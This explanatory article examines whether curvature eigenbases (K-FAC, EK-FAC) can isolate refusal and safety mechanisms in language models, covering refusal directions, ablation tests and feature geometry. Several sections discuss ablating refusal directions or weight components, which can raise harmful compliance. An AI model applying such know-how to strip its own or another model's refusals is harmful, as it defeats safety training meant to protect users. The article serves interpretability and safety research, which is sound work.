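# Can curvature eigenbases isolate the internal structure behind refusal and safety behaviour?

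## What is refusal, and what would it mean to isolate its mechanism?

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks. Models refuse for several reasons, such as lacking knowledge, but the refusals that matter for safety are those of harmful requests, like one for help with a fraud. Developers train models to refuse these requests and measure the behaviour by counting how often models refuse or comply. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and utility is performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety.

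Counting replies doesn't show what happens inside the network. Interpretability researchers have looked for the part that produces refusals, both in the signals that pass through a model and in its weights. One way to divide up the weights uses curvature, which is how fast the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. Whether such a division picks out a refusal mechanism depends on what counts as isolating one, and explaining that requires some background on how these networks compute.

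### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector of d numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

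h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position by itself:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ maps the stream into a wider space, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₂ maps the result back. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many refusal studies, d is 4,096 and the wider space has 14,336 dimensions, so each MLP matrix holds about 59 million numbers. (Its MLP also has a third, gating matrix, which makes no difference to what follows.)

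The entries of these matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Activations are the vectors the network computes as it runs, and they vary with the prompt and the token.

A direction in activation space is then a vector v with as many entries as the activation. A researcher can measure how much of v an activation contains (the projection v·h), add more of it, or subtract the component that is there. A direction in weight space is a change to a weight matrix and has the shape of that matrix. The simplest kind, a rank-one direction, pairs an output vector u with an input vector a. Adding a small amount ε of it to a matrix W gives

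(W + ε u aᵀ)x = Wx + ε (a·x) u.

So the layer writes extra u in proportion to how far its input x points along a, and its output doesn't change when a·x is zero. In practice, this means a weight change affects only prompts that produce an input along a, whereas adding v to the activations shifts them equally on every prompt. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for safety in the weights by splitting matrices into rank-one components to find which ones mattered for safe replies.

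A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents and uses, such as a text being in French or a request being about poison. Researchers often model features as directions φ in activation space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight is the strength of one feature. Single neurons rarely serve as features, because many respond to several unrelated things.

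The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. If φ₁ and φ₂ have unit length and a cosine of 0.2, an activation with five units of φ₂ and none of φ₁ still shows one unit of φ₁ when projected onto it, and an edit aimed at φ₁ also affects φ₂. Because there are more features than dimensions, no orthogonal basis can give every feature its own direction. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, with some reason, citing a 2024 result that neurons can come to respond to unrelated concepts even when the network has enough room to represent them separately.

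### How training produces refusals

A model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text rarely refuses requests. The most common remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example replies, including refusals of harmful prompts, and adjusts the weights to make each token of those replies more probable. Few of the examples need to be refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the model then replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

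The loss in this procedure depends on the reply's wording and has no term for harm, so any internal route from the prompt to "I can't help with that" lowers it equally well. We should therefore expect the route to vary with the training, and it seems to. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open base models in three ways: on plain example replies, on replies preceded by reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the harmful compliance rate on one benchmark fell from 72.1% to 31.0% with plain replies, 7.9% with reasoning and 0.0% with ORPO. Over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 36.0%, 0.8% and 31.6%, in the same order.

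In all three models, the activation direction separating harmful from harmless prompts also differed by training method, and the reasoning-trained version differed most from the others. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method shapes refusal beyond the effect of the data. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because ORPO needed paired replies and so used a different set of prompts. Still, it would be rash to assume that all models share one refusal mechanism.

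Refusal can also be partial. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI had trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The reasoning model o3, trained this way, answered a neutrally phrased question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the two stages of its earlier safety training, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but changed the reward in the second stage. The new reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare "no" gets little. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A direction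 that switches flat refusals on and off in an older model may have no counterpart in a model trained with this reward.

### One request, followed through

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example of refusal in which the steps are fairly easy to see. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the two together give off a toxic gas, though it will advertise either one alone. No single word in the prompt is alarming, so the model first has to interpret the request, including that the advertisement would have people use both products at once. It then has to identify the harm, select a refusal rather than an advertisement with a warning, and word the reply, which for this model usually starts with "I".

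Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from that "I", using a stand-in network built from features that people can label more easily than neurons. Across harmful requests in general, they found that features for particular dangers fed into broader "harmful request" features, which in turn fed into features for refusing. Sets of features fitted only to pretraining text contained very few refusal features. They therefore hypothesised that pretraining teaches a model about many sorts of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these to each other and to refusal. The tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example is better evidence that such a route exists than that most refusals take it.

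*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's recognition of harm and its decision to decline can be changed one without the other, as we would expect if they are separate steps. The paper takes a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse. The paper distinguishes the two by appending a question that asks whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

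The first half of that result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents more than a tendency to refuse. The second half is weaker, because a direction that merely promotes refusing words would also be expected to produce "No". A reader raised a related point under a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, and the researchers conceded that their refusal direction may elicit refusal tokens directly, without any "true refusal" behind them. The decision to refuse therefore remains hard to separate from the wording of a refusal.

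The steps also look more separate in some layers of the network than in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most alike around layer 12, where a test could easily mistake one for the other, and nearly orthogonal in late layers. The researchers found the same general structure in five model families.

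Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of prompts to compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as questions about invented people. The shift in activations from an answerable prompt to a refused one was similar for both kinds, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. The similarity peaked a quarter to half of the way through the network, while the differences between the two kinds appeared mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues describe a model that first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. That may go too far, since the grounds could have affected earlier layers in a form their measurements missed. But the overlap is large enough that a direction controlling refusals of harmful requests might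 control declining in general and have little to do with safety.

### Five tests of isolation

The basic experiment is ablation, which means removing a direction, feature or weight component to see which behaviour depends on it. A single ablation shows little on its own. A direction in activation space or weight space isolates refusal to the extent that it passes five tests.

1. Necessity: removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests.
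2. Sufficiency: adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer.
3. Selectivity: utility and over-refusal barely move when the direction is removed.
4. Interpretability: a person can say what the direction responds to, and can use that description to predict how it will respond to new cases.
5. Stability: other data of the same kind give the same direction.

Barez and colleagues propose measures for all of these, but their sufficiency test switches off everything except the component in question and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Adding a direction to an otherwise intact model is a more lenient test, because a hard enough push may cause a refusal through a path the model never uses on its own. A necessity test can miss a component that contributes to refusal, because if two pathways can each produce a refusal, removing one of them changes nothing. The natural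 baseline for both tests is random directions of the same size, which show how much effect any disturbance of that strength would have.

The fourth test requires prediction because a label can fit every example already collected and still fail on new ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature that seemed to concern making bombs, judging by the texts that activated it most, but those texts came from too narrow a collection. When researchers wrote more varied prompts, a username that happened to contain the letters "bomb" activated the feature more strongly than any of the original examples had.

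In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly drawn directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, so even a cosine of 0.3 between two estimates of a direction shows far more stability than chance would produce. This baseline is easy to exceed, though, because real activations are concentrated in a small part of the space, and unrelated directions computed from them may have a larger cosine than random ones. A subspace can also pass the fifth test when the individual directions within it fail. Anthropic's researchers mention a comparison of repeated training runs in which a group of frequently active features spanned much the same subspace each time, while the individual directions within it differed.

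Selectivity is perhaps the easiest test to underrate, because a direction can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency and still have nothing to do with harm. Suppose a direction helps a model form first-person sentences. In this invented case, the intact model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, as counted by phrases such as "I'm sorry". With the direction removed, it produces strings of disconnected words that contain no refusal phrases, so the count falls to 0 and the direction looks necessary. With the direction added, the model starts nearly every reply with "I". Safety training has made that the usual start of a refusal, so many replies to harmless questions go on to decline, and the direction looks sufficient too. But with the direction removed, the model also produces disconnected words when asked for a bread recipe, which shows that the direction isn't selective for refusal.

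Whether an experimenter would notice that the model is broken depends on the scoring. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, point out that matching refusal phrases does not check whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so they add a classifier that detects harmful content. Disconnected words would then count as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, which ought to raise suspicion. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the reply lacks a refusal phrase, so on their measure the broken model would appear to comply with everything. Noticing the damage would then depend largely on their utility score, an average over six tasks. In all six, the model chooses between given answers, and it may still rank those correctly after losing the ability to write a paragraph.

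## How is a curvature eigenbasis computed?

A curvature eigenbasis splits a weight matrix into rank-one directions and scores each one by how sharply the loss curves along it. Computing it requires two averages over a body of text and several approximations. Some of these approximations matter a good deal for refusal because it is an occasional behaviour.

### The loss around a trained model

Stack all the weights of a network into one long vector θ, and let L(θ) be the average loss. For a small change Δθ,

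L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀ Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

The gradient ∇L holds the slope of the loss for each weight. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives. Its entry (p, q) is the rate at which the slope for weight p changes as weight q moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, so H alone determines how much a small change in the weights raises the loss. A small step of length ε along a unit vector d raises it by ½ ε² dᵀHd, where dᵀHd is the curvature along d. The eigenvectors of H are convenient directions because moving along two of them at once raises the loss by the sum of the separate increases.

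Nobody can store H for a large model. A single MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 59 million weights, so its block of the Hessian H would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up nearly seven petabytes at two bytes per entry. H can also have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train networks to convergence, and that loss landscapes are often flat or negatively curved in some directions.

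The usual substitute is the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇log p(ŷ|x) ∇log p(ŷ|x)ᵀ].

Here x is a context taken from the text, ŷ is a next token drawn from the model's own predicted distribution, and the gradients are with respect to θ. Because F is an average of outer products, it has no negative eigenvalues. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) derives that, for a small change Δθ in the weights, ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ is approximately the KL divergence (a standard measure of difference between probability distributions) between the model's old predictions and its new ones. A small step along a direction of high Fisher curvature therefore changes the predictions a lot, for better or worse.

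The chain rule splits H into two parts, which shows when H agrees with F. The first part, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss function. The second part contains the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by the model's errors. Language models train on softmax cross-entropy, whose second derivatives depend on the predicted probabilities and not on which token came next. The first part therefore equals F exactly, and F and H differ only by the second part.

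*EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) treats the second part as roughly zero at a minimum of the loss. Strictly, a minimum isn't enough, because the errors are sure to cancel only if, for each context, the model's probabilities match how often each token follows it. A well-trained language model probably comes fairly close to this on text like its training data, and less close on other text.

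### Factoring the Fisher matrix

F is as large as H, so it needs an approximation too. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC approximates F in a form small enough to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) fitted a refined version to the MLP matrices of language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

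Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input activation a into an output s = Wa, and let g be the gradient of log p(ŷ|x) with respect to s. A change in the entry W_ij changes s_i by a_j times as much, so the gradient for that entry is g_i a_j and the gradient for the whole matrix is g aᵀ. Written out row by row as a vector, this is g ⊗ a, where the Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of its first factor by that entry times the whole second factor. The block of F that belongs to W is then

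F_W = E[(g ⊗ a)(g ⊗ a)ᵀ] = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ].

This much is exact when W acts once per example. K-FAC adds two assumptions. It treats layers as independent, which sets every part of F that links two different matrices to zero. Within a layer, it treats the activations as independent of the gradients, so that the average of the product becomes the product of the averages:

F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A.

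A is the activation covariance and G is the gradient covariance, both computed without subtracting the mean. Writing W out column by column gives A ⊗ G instead, so both orders appear in the literature. For the Llama matrix, A and G together have about 222 million entries, less than four times as many as W.

The eigenvectors now come almost for free. Let G have eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues λ_i, and let A have eigenvectors v_j with eigenvalues μ_j. In matrix form, G ⊗ A turns a weight direction X into GXA, and

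G (u_i v_jᵀ) A = λ_i μ_j u_i v_jᵀ.

Each rank-one matrix u_i v_jᵀ is therefore an eigenvector, with curvature λ_i μ_j. Here μ_j is the mean square of the activations along v_j, and λ_i is the mean square of the gradients along u_i. A component has high curvature if the layer's inputs are often large along v_j and the model's predictions are sensitive to the layer's output along u_i. There are as many components as W has entries, but they are built from far fewer vectors. In the Llama example, pairing 4,096 input vectors with 14,336 output vectors gives all 59 million components.

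K-FAC's independence assumption can rank curvature components in the wrong order. Dangel and colleagues list cases in which the factorisation is exact, such as a data set with a single example, or a network without nonlinearities trained on squared error, but neither describes a language model. In an invented example, the activation is a₁ and the gradient lies along g₁ at 90% of token positions. At the other 10%, where the model is about to refuse, they are a₂ and g₂. All four vectors have unit length, a₁ is orthogonal to a₂, and g₁ is orthogonal to g₂. The true curvature is 0.9 along g₁a₁ᵀ, 0.1 along g₂a₂ᵀ, and zero along the mixed pairs g₁a₂ᵀ and g₂a₁ᵀ, which never occur. K-FAC averages the activation and gradient terms separately and multiplies the results, which gives 0.81 for g₁a₁ᵀ, 0.09 for each mixed pair and 0.01 for g₂a₂ᵀ. It therefore ranks the refusal component last, below two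 components whose true curvature is zero.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of G ⊗ A and measures the curvature along each one directly:

Λ_ij = E[(u_iᵀ g aᵀ v_j)²].

In the invented case this recovers 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) shows that, with the eigenvectors fixed, these values give the smallest squared error in approximating F_W. K-FAC's products generally can't match that error because they have fewer degrees of freedom. For a layer with n inputs and p outputs, *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) counts n + p degrees of freedom in K-FAC's eigenvalues and n × p in EK-FAC's. For the Llama matrix, that is 18,432 for K-FAC and 59 million for EK-FAC.

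The correction also helps in transformers, where the same W acts at every token and the gradient for a sequence is therefore a sum of terms g aᵀ, one per token. Grosse and colleagues consider two extremes. A sequence of T tokens has T times the curvature of a single token if the terms are independent, and T² times if they are identical. They expect directions for grammatical roles to lie near the first extreme and directions for global topics nearer the second. They therefore compute A and G as if tokens were independent, then fit Λ using the full summed gradients. The harmfulness of a request may well persist through a reply much as a topic does, in which case plain K-FAC would rank the directions for harmfulness too low.

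However, EK-FAC can't correct the eigenvectors. Grosse and colleagues note that it may miss sizeable interactions between components if the correlations between tokens don't align with the basis. It also requires another pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues used both versions to trace the outputs of small GPT-2-type models back to training examples, and saw no clear improvement from the correction. But that task uses the inverse of the whole curvature matrix, so their result is weak evidence about the order of individual components.

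Both versions depend on drawing the label ŷ from the model's predictions. Using the token that really came next gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which takes less compute but isn't a reliable measure of curvature. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to opening with "I", which starts a refusal, and 0.1 to opening with "Sure". The gradient with respect to the score for "I" is 0.1 if the label is "I" and −0.9 if it is "Sure". With sampled labels, the mean square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature of the loss at that point. The empirical Fisher partly measures how surprising the text is to the model, so it gives 0.01 if the text always continues with "I" and 0.81 if it always continues with "Sure".

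The sampled tokens serve only as labels, and the model's context is still the original text. Dangel and colleagues report that one sample per example is usual in practice. Even with correctly drawn labels, a refusal contributes little to G at any token the model predicts with near certainty. For example, if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.999, the curvature at that token falls to about 0.001.

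### What it costs to delete a component

Because the components form a complete orthonormal basis, W can be rewritten in it without loss:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, so that W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ.

The columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A, and C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j is the amount of component (i, j) that W contains. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, call λ_i μ_j the curvature mass of a component. To reduce recitation of memorised text, they keep the components with the highest mass, up to a chosen share of the total, and set the remaining entries of C to zero.

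Curvature mass isn't the cost of a deletion. Deleting component (i, j) changes W by −C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, a step of length |C_ij| along a direction with curvature λ_i μ_j. At a minimum, the loss therefore rises by about

½ λ_i μ_j C_ij².

A small example shows how far the two can differ. If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four masses are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The values of C are invented.

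| Component | Curvature mass | Share of total | C_ij | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 4 × 9 = 36 | 72% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 × 9 = 9 | 18% | 1 | 4.5 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8% | 2 | 8 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2% | 1 | 0.5 |

A 60% mass threshold keeps only the first component, which has 72% of the mass. A 90% threshold keeps the first two components and deletes the others, which raises the loss by 8.5. But W contains very little of the first component, so deleting the first and fourth instead would raise the loss by only 0.68.

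Mass alone still describes how strongly the predictions would respond if the weights moved along a direction, for example during fine-tuning. A ranking for ablation should also include C_ij, as Wang and colleagues' ranking does. They apply the formula to image classifiers and report shrinking a wide ResNet32 to a tenth of its size with negligible loss of accuracy.

They work in this basis because removing several components together raises the loss by close to the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. This often isn't true of the original weights. In their example with three weights, an older method predicts that removing two of them will raise the loss by 0.02, but it actually rises by 1.99. Removing either weight raises the loss only slightly if the other is adjusted to compensate, which is impossible when both are removed. If two refusal pathways in different layers back each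 other up in this way, K-FAC will miss it because it sets every curvature term between layers to zero.

The formula assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. Elsewhere the slope adds a term, −C_ij u_iᵀ(∇_W L)v_j, where ∇_W L is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. This could matter for a safety-trained model, which may no longer be near a minimum on ordinary pretraining text. The KL reading of the Fisher matrix avoids the problem. The KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the edited model's has no slope term at any setting of the intact weights, because it is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative. So ½ λ_i μ_j C_ij² still estimates how far a small deletion moves the predictions, subject to K-FAC's own errors. The estimate is much less reliable for a rule that discards most of a matrix at once, because that change is large.

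Either way, the increase in loss from deleting a component is averaged over all the text. If one token in a thousand belongs to the start of a refusal, and a deletion raises the loss on those tokens by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by 0.005. Deleting a component that is necessary for refusal can therefore barely change the average loss.

### Leaving out the gradients

Computing A takes only forward passes through the model. Its eigenvectors are the uncentred principal components of the layer's input, so they lie in activation space, where a researcher can compare them directly with a refusal direction. A researcher may therefore be tempted to skip G.

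Using A alone amounts to setting G to the identity matrix, as if a change in any direction of the layer's output mattered equally. For linear regression with squared error this is exactly right, as a worked example by Dangel and colleagues shows. Inside a deep network it discards the effect of the output on the predictions. Suppose we remove the input direction v_j from W altogether. The output changes by a mean square of

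μ_j ‖W v_j‖² = μ_j Σ_i C_ij²,

whereas the estimated rise in loss is ½ μ_j Σ_i λ_i C_ij². With the numbers in the table, removing v₁ changes the output by 9.09 and removing v₂ changes it by 5, so v₁ looks more important. But the loss rises by 4.68 without v₁ and by 8.5 without v₂, because v₂ feeds mainly into the output direction that the predictions are more sensitive to. ActSVD, the method by which Wei and colleagues split weight matrices into ranked components, also works from changes in a layer's output without using gradients.

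A second drawback is that A is computed without subtracting the mean activation, m, so it equals the ordinary covariance plus m mᵀ. If m is large, the top eigenvector points roughly along it. Nearly all prompts share that direction, so it may do little to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

As a compromise, Merullo and colleagues project activations onto the eigenvectors of A but order those eigenvectors using the eigenvalues of both matrices. They use the projections to measure how strongly different kinds of text activate different parts of the basis.

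### The text behind the statistics

A and G are averages over the text that the researcher runs through the model, so the basis depends on both the model and the data set. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, in sequences of 512, from the pretraining mixtures of OLMo, an open language model. They argue that averaging favours mechanisms that many inputs share, because directions that are sharply curved for only a few examples differ from one example to the next and so have low curvature in the average.

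Refusals are presumably rare in that kind of text. Their share affects the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. In a two-dimensional example, suppose activations on ordinary text are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 3 and 1 along the two axes, so the top eigenvector is the first axis. Suppose harmful requests produce activations only along the diagonal, at 45° to that axis, with a mean square of 8. If harmful requests make up 1% of the tokens, the top eigenvector of A is only about 1° from the first axis. If they make up half, it is 38° from that axis and 7° from the diagonal.

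Harmful requests share much besides being harmful, such as their topics and the form of an instruction, and if a researcher used only these requests, the top eigenvectors would reflect all of it. A set of harmless instructions on similar topics would give a basis for comparison. For G, the researcher must also choose whether to collect gradients at every token or only in the reply. Using every token mixes in the model's predictions about the user's wording, which have nothing to do with whether the model will refuse.

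## Do the eigenvectors match the features a network uses?

Even with well-chosen text and exact values for A and G, the eigenvectors may differ from the features the network uses. Eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are orthogonal (or can be chosen to be, where eigenvalues tie), while features need not be. The reasons for doubt are easiest to follow for A, whose eigenvectors lie in the same activation space as the features, but they also apply to G.

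### Two features in two dimensions

Take two features with directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Let their strengths α₁ and α₂ each have a mean square of 1, and let the average of α₁α₂ be zero, as happens when the two are never active on the same token. Then

A = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ,

a matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The first eigenvector is the normalised sum of the features, (0.89, 0.45), and the second is their normalised difference, (0.45, −0.89). The first has a cosine of 0.89 with both features, and the second has a cosine of 0.45 in size with both, so neither eigenvector recovers a feature. If f₂ represented harmful requests and f₁ something useful, removing the top eigenvector would take away 80% of the squared length of each, and the edit would fail the selectivity test.

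Correlation between the features doesn't make the eigenvectors match them any better. If the average of α₁α₂ rises to 0.5, the eigenvectors don't change and the eigenvalues become 2.4 and 0.2. Correlated features may be the more realistic case for refusal, since features for harm and for declining presumably tend to be active together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features.

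Unequal strength helps separate the features. If the mean square of α₂ falls to 0.01, the top eigenvector lies within 0.3° of f₁. The second must be orthogonal to the first, so it lies close to (0, 1), the direction of the part of f₂ orthogonal to f₁. Its cosine with f₂ is about 0.80. Removing it takes away about 64% of f₂'s squared length and almost nothing of f₁, which might be enough for an ablation. A refusal feature that is rare in pretraining text could be like f₂ here. But a real layer has many weak features sharing the dimensions that the strong ones leave over, and those of similar strength would mix with each other just as f₁ and f₂ did at first.

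In this example, if f₁ and f₂ are never active together, every activation lies on one of two lines through the origin, and a plot of the activations would show both. But A keeps only averages of squares and products, so a network with different features could have the same A. For instance, features along the sum and difference directions, with mean squares of 1.6 and 0.4, give the matrix above. No method that uses A alone can therefore determine which pair of features the network has. Sparse autoencoders try to use the fact that only a few features are active at once, which A leaves out.

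### More features than dimensions

A d × d covariance matrix has only d eigenvectors, so a layer that stores its features in superposition has more features than eigenvectors. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that store signals such as images, gives this limit as a reason to use sparse autoencoders instead of principal components.

The limit still applies to K-FAC's 59 million components for the Llama matrix, because they all use the same 4,096 orthogonal input directions. A feature that doesn't match one of those directions is spread across several of them, and every component that responds to it also responds to other features.

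Methods that don't require orthogonal directions can avoid this limit, at least in small cases. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) trained a toy network to store five features in two hidden dimensions. They then learned a set of rank-one weight directions so that a few of them could approximately reconstruct the loss gradient for any one input. The five directions they found were nearly parallel to the network's five embeddings, and moving the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs that contained the corresponding feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers relate to interference between features active in the same input. *Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023) approximates each example's Fisher matrix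 as a non-negative mixture of rank-one matrices shared by all examples. Unlike K-FAC, neither method averages the curvature first, so both can use the fact that different examples depend on different directions.

The eigenvectors of A would do badly on the five-feature problem because they supply only two input directions. And if the five features are equally strong and evenly spaced around a circle, A is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector and the two that a computer returns are arbitrary.

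### Near-equal eigenvalues

Exact ties between eigenvalues are unusual in real data, but near-ties cause much the same trouble. A small change in a matrix rotates its eigenvectors by an angle that depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between eigenvalues. Suppose A is diagonal with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and re-estimating it from a second sample of text adds 0.01 to each off-diagonal entry. The eigenvectors then rotate by 0.3°. If the eigenvalues were 1.01 and 1.00, the same change would rotate them by 32°.

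Seung, Lee and Ko (2025), in *MAC*, examined the K-FAC factors of three small image classifiers and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of much smaller, nearly equal ones. If language models have a similar spectrum, most individual eigenvectors will fail the stability test, though the subspace the tail spans may be quite stable. This is one reason to trust results about wide bands of the spectrum more than a label on a single eigenvector. Merullo and colleagues compare bands, such as the top 10% and the bottom 50%, so their measurements are fairly insensitive to rotation within a band.

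The top eigenvectors are steadier but not necessarily more informative. Seung and colleagues found that the first eigenvector of A had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the mean activation in the layers they checked. They attribute the large mean partly to ReLU, a nonlinearity that never outputs negative numbers, so the effect may be weaker at the input to a language model's MLP.

### The same network in different units

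The eigenvectors also depend on the arbitrary units of the network's activations. Cain (2026) describes the general case in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Multiplying a layer's activations h by any invertible matrix D and replacing the next weight matrix W with WD⁻¹ leaves the product Wh unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. But A becomes DADᵀ, which generally has different eigenvectors.

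If D doubles the second coordinate in the two-feature example, the features become (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), with the same strengths as before. The top eigenvector of the original covariance had a cosine of 0.89 with both features. The top eigenvector of the new covariance has a cosine of 0.48 with the first feature and 0.99 with the second. A researcher who saw only this version of the network might conclude that the top eigenvector had isolated f₂.

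Real language models allow rescalings of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B normalises the residual stream and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before passing it to the MLP. Doubling one gain and halving the weights that multiply that coordinate changes A but leaves every reply the same. K-FAC's estimate of how far a given edit moves the predictions also stays the same, provided the edit is rewritten in the new units. But the eigenvectors change, so a researcher who uses them to choose edits will consider different ones.

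Cain measured how much such transformations affect comparisons between activations. In a small digit classifier, one of them changed cosine similarities by 0.13 on average and replaced roughly 28% of each activation's nearest neighbours, while the predictions agreed on every example. In an image network, the average change in cosine was 0.05. These experiments didn't examine eigenvectors, but they give reason for caution about any cosine between an eigenvector and a refusal direction. However, a trained network's units aren't completely arbitrary, because training usually penalises large weights, which favours some of the equivalent versions over others. Still, there is no obvious reason the favoured version should make features orthogonal.

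### The Local Interaction Basis

One group of researchers tried to build a basis without this dependence on units. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used both activations and gradients, and a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), derives an earlier version of their basis from K-FAC's assumptions. The method has two steps for each layer:

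1. Subtract the mean activation, find the principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1. This is called whitening.
2. Compute the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened activations, over the whole data set. Rotate to the singular vectors of these gradients, drop directions that hardly affect the next layer, and scale the others by how much they do.

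The procedure starts at the final layer and works backwards, because step 2 needs the next layer's features.

The two-feature example shows why this is an improvement in principle. If the strengths of f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated, whitening makes the two features orthogonal, whatever the angle between them was. It also makes all the eigenvalues of the covariance equal, so the activations no longer determine a rotation and the gradients are used to set it. If the next layer reads α₁ and α₂ separately and depends more on one than the other, step 2 returns exactly the two features. The companion paper shows that the result is the same in any units, up to reflections, unless some eigenvalues of the gradient matrix are equal. The method still can't find more features than there are dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues knew this, and chose to test whether a basis without extra directions would be enough.

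The clearest success came from small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of images of animals and vehicles. In every layer, a single direction captured nearly all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. The final layer's direction had an AUC of 0.932, almost as high as the 0.946 of the model's own output. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Principal components spread the same distinction over several directions.

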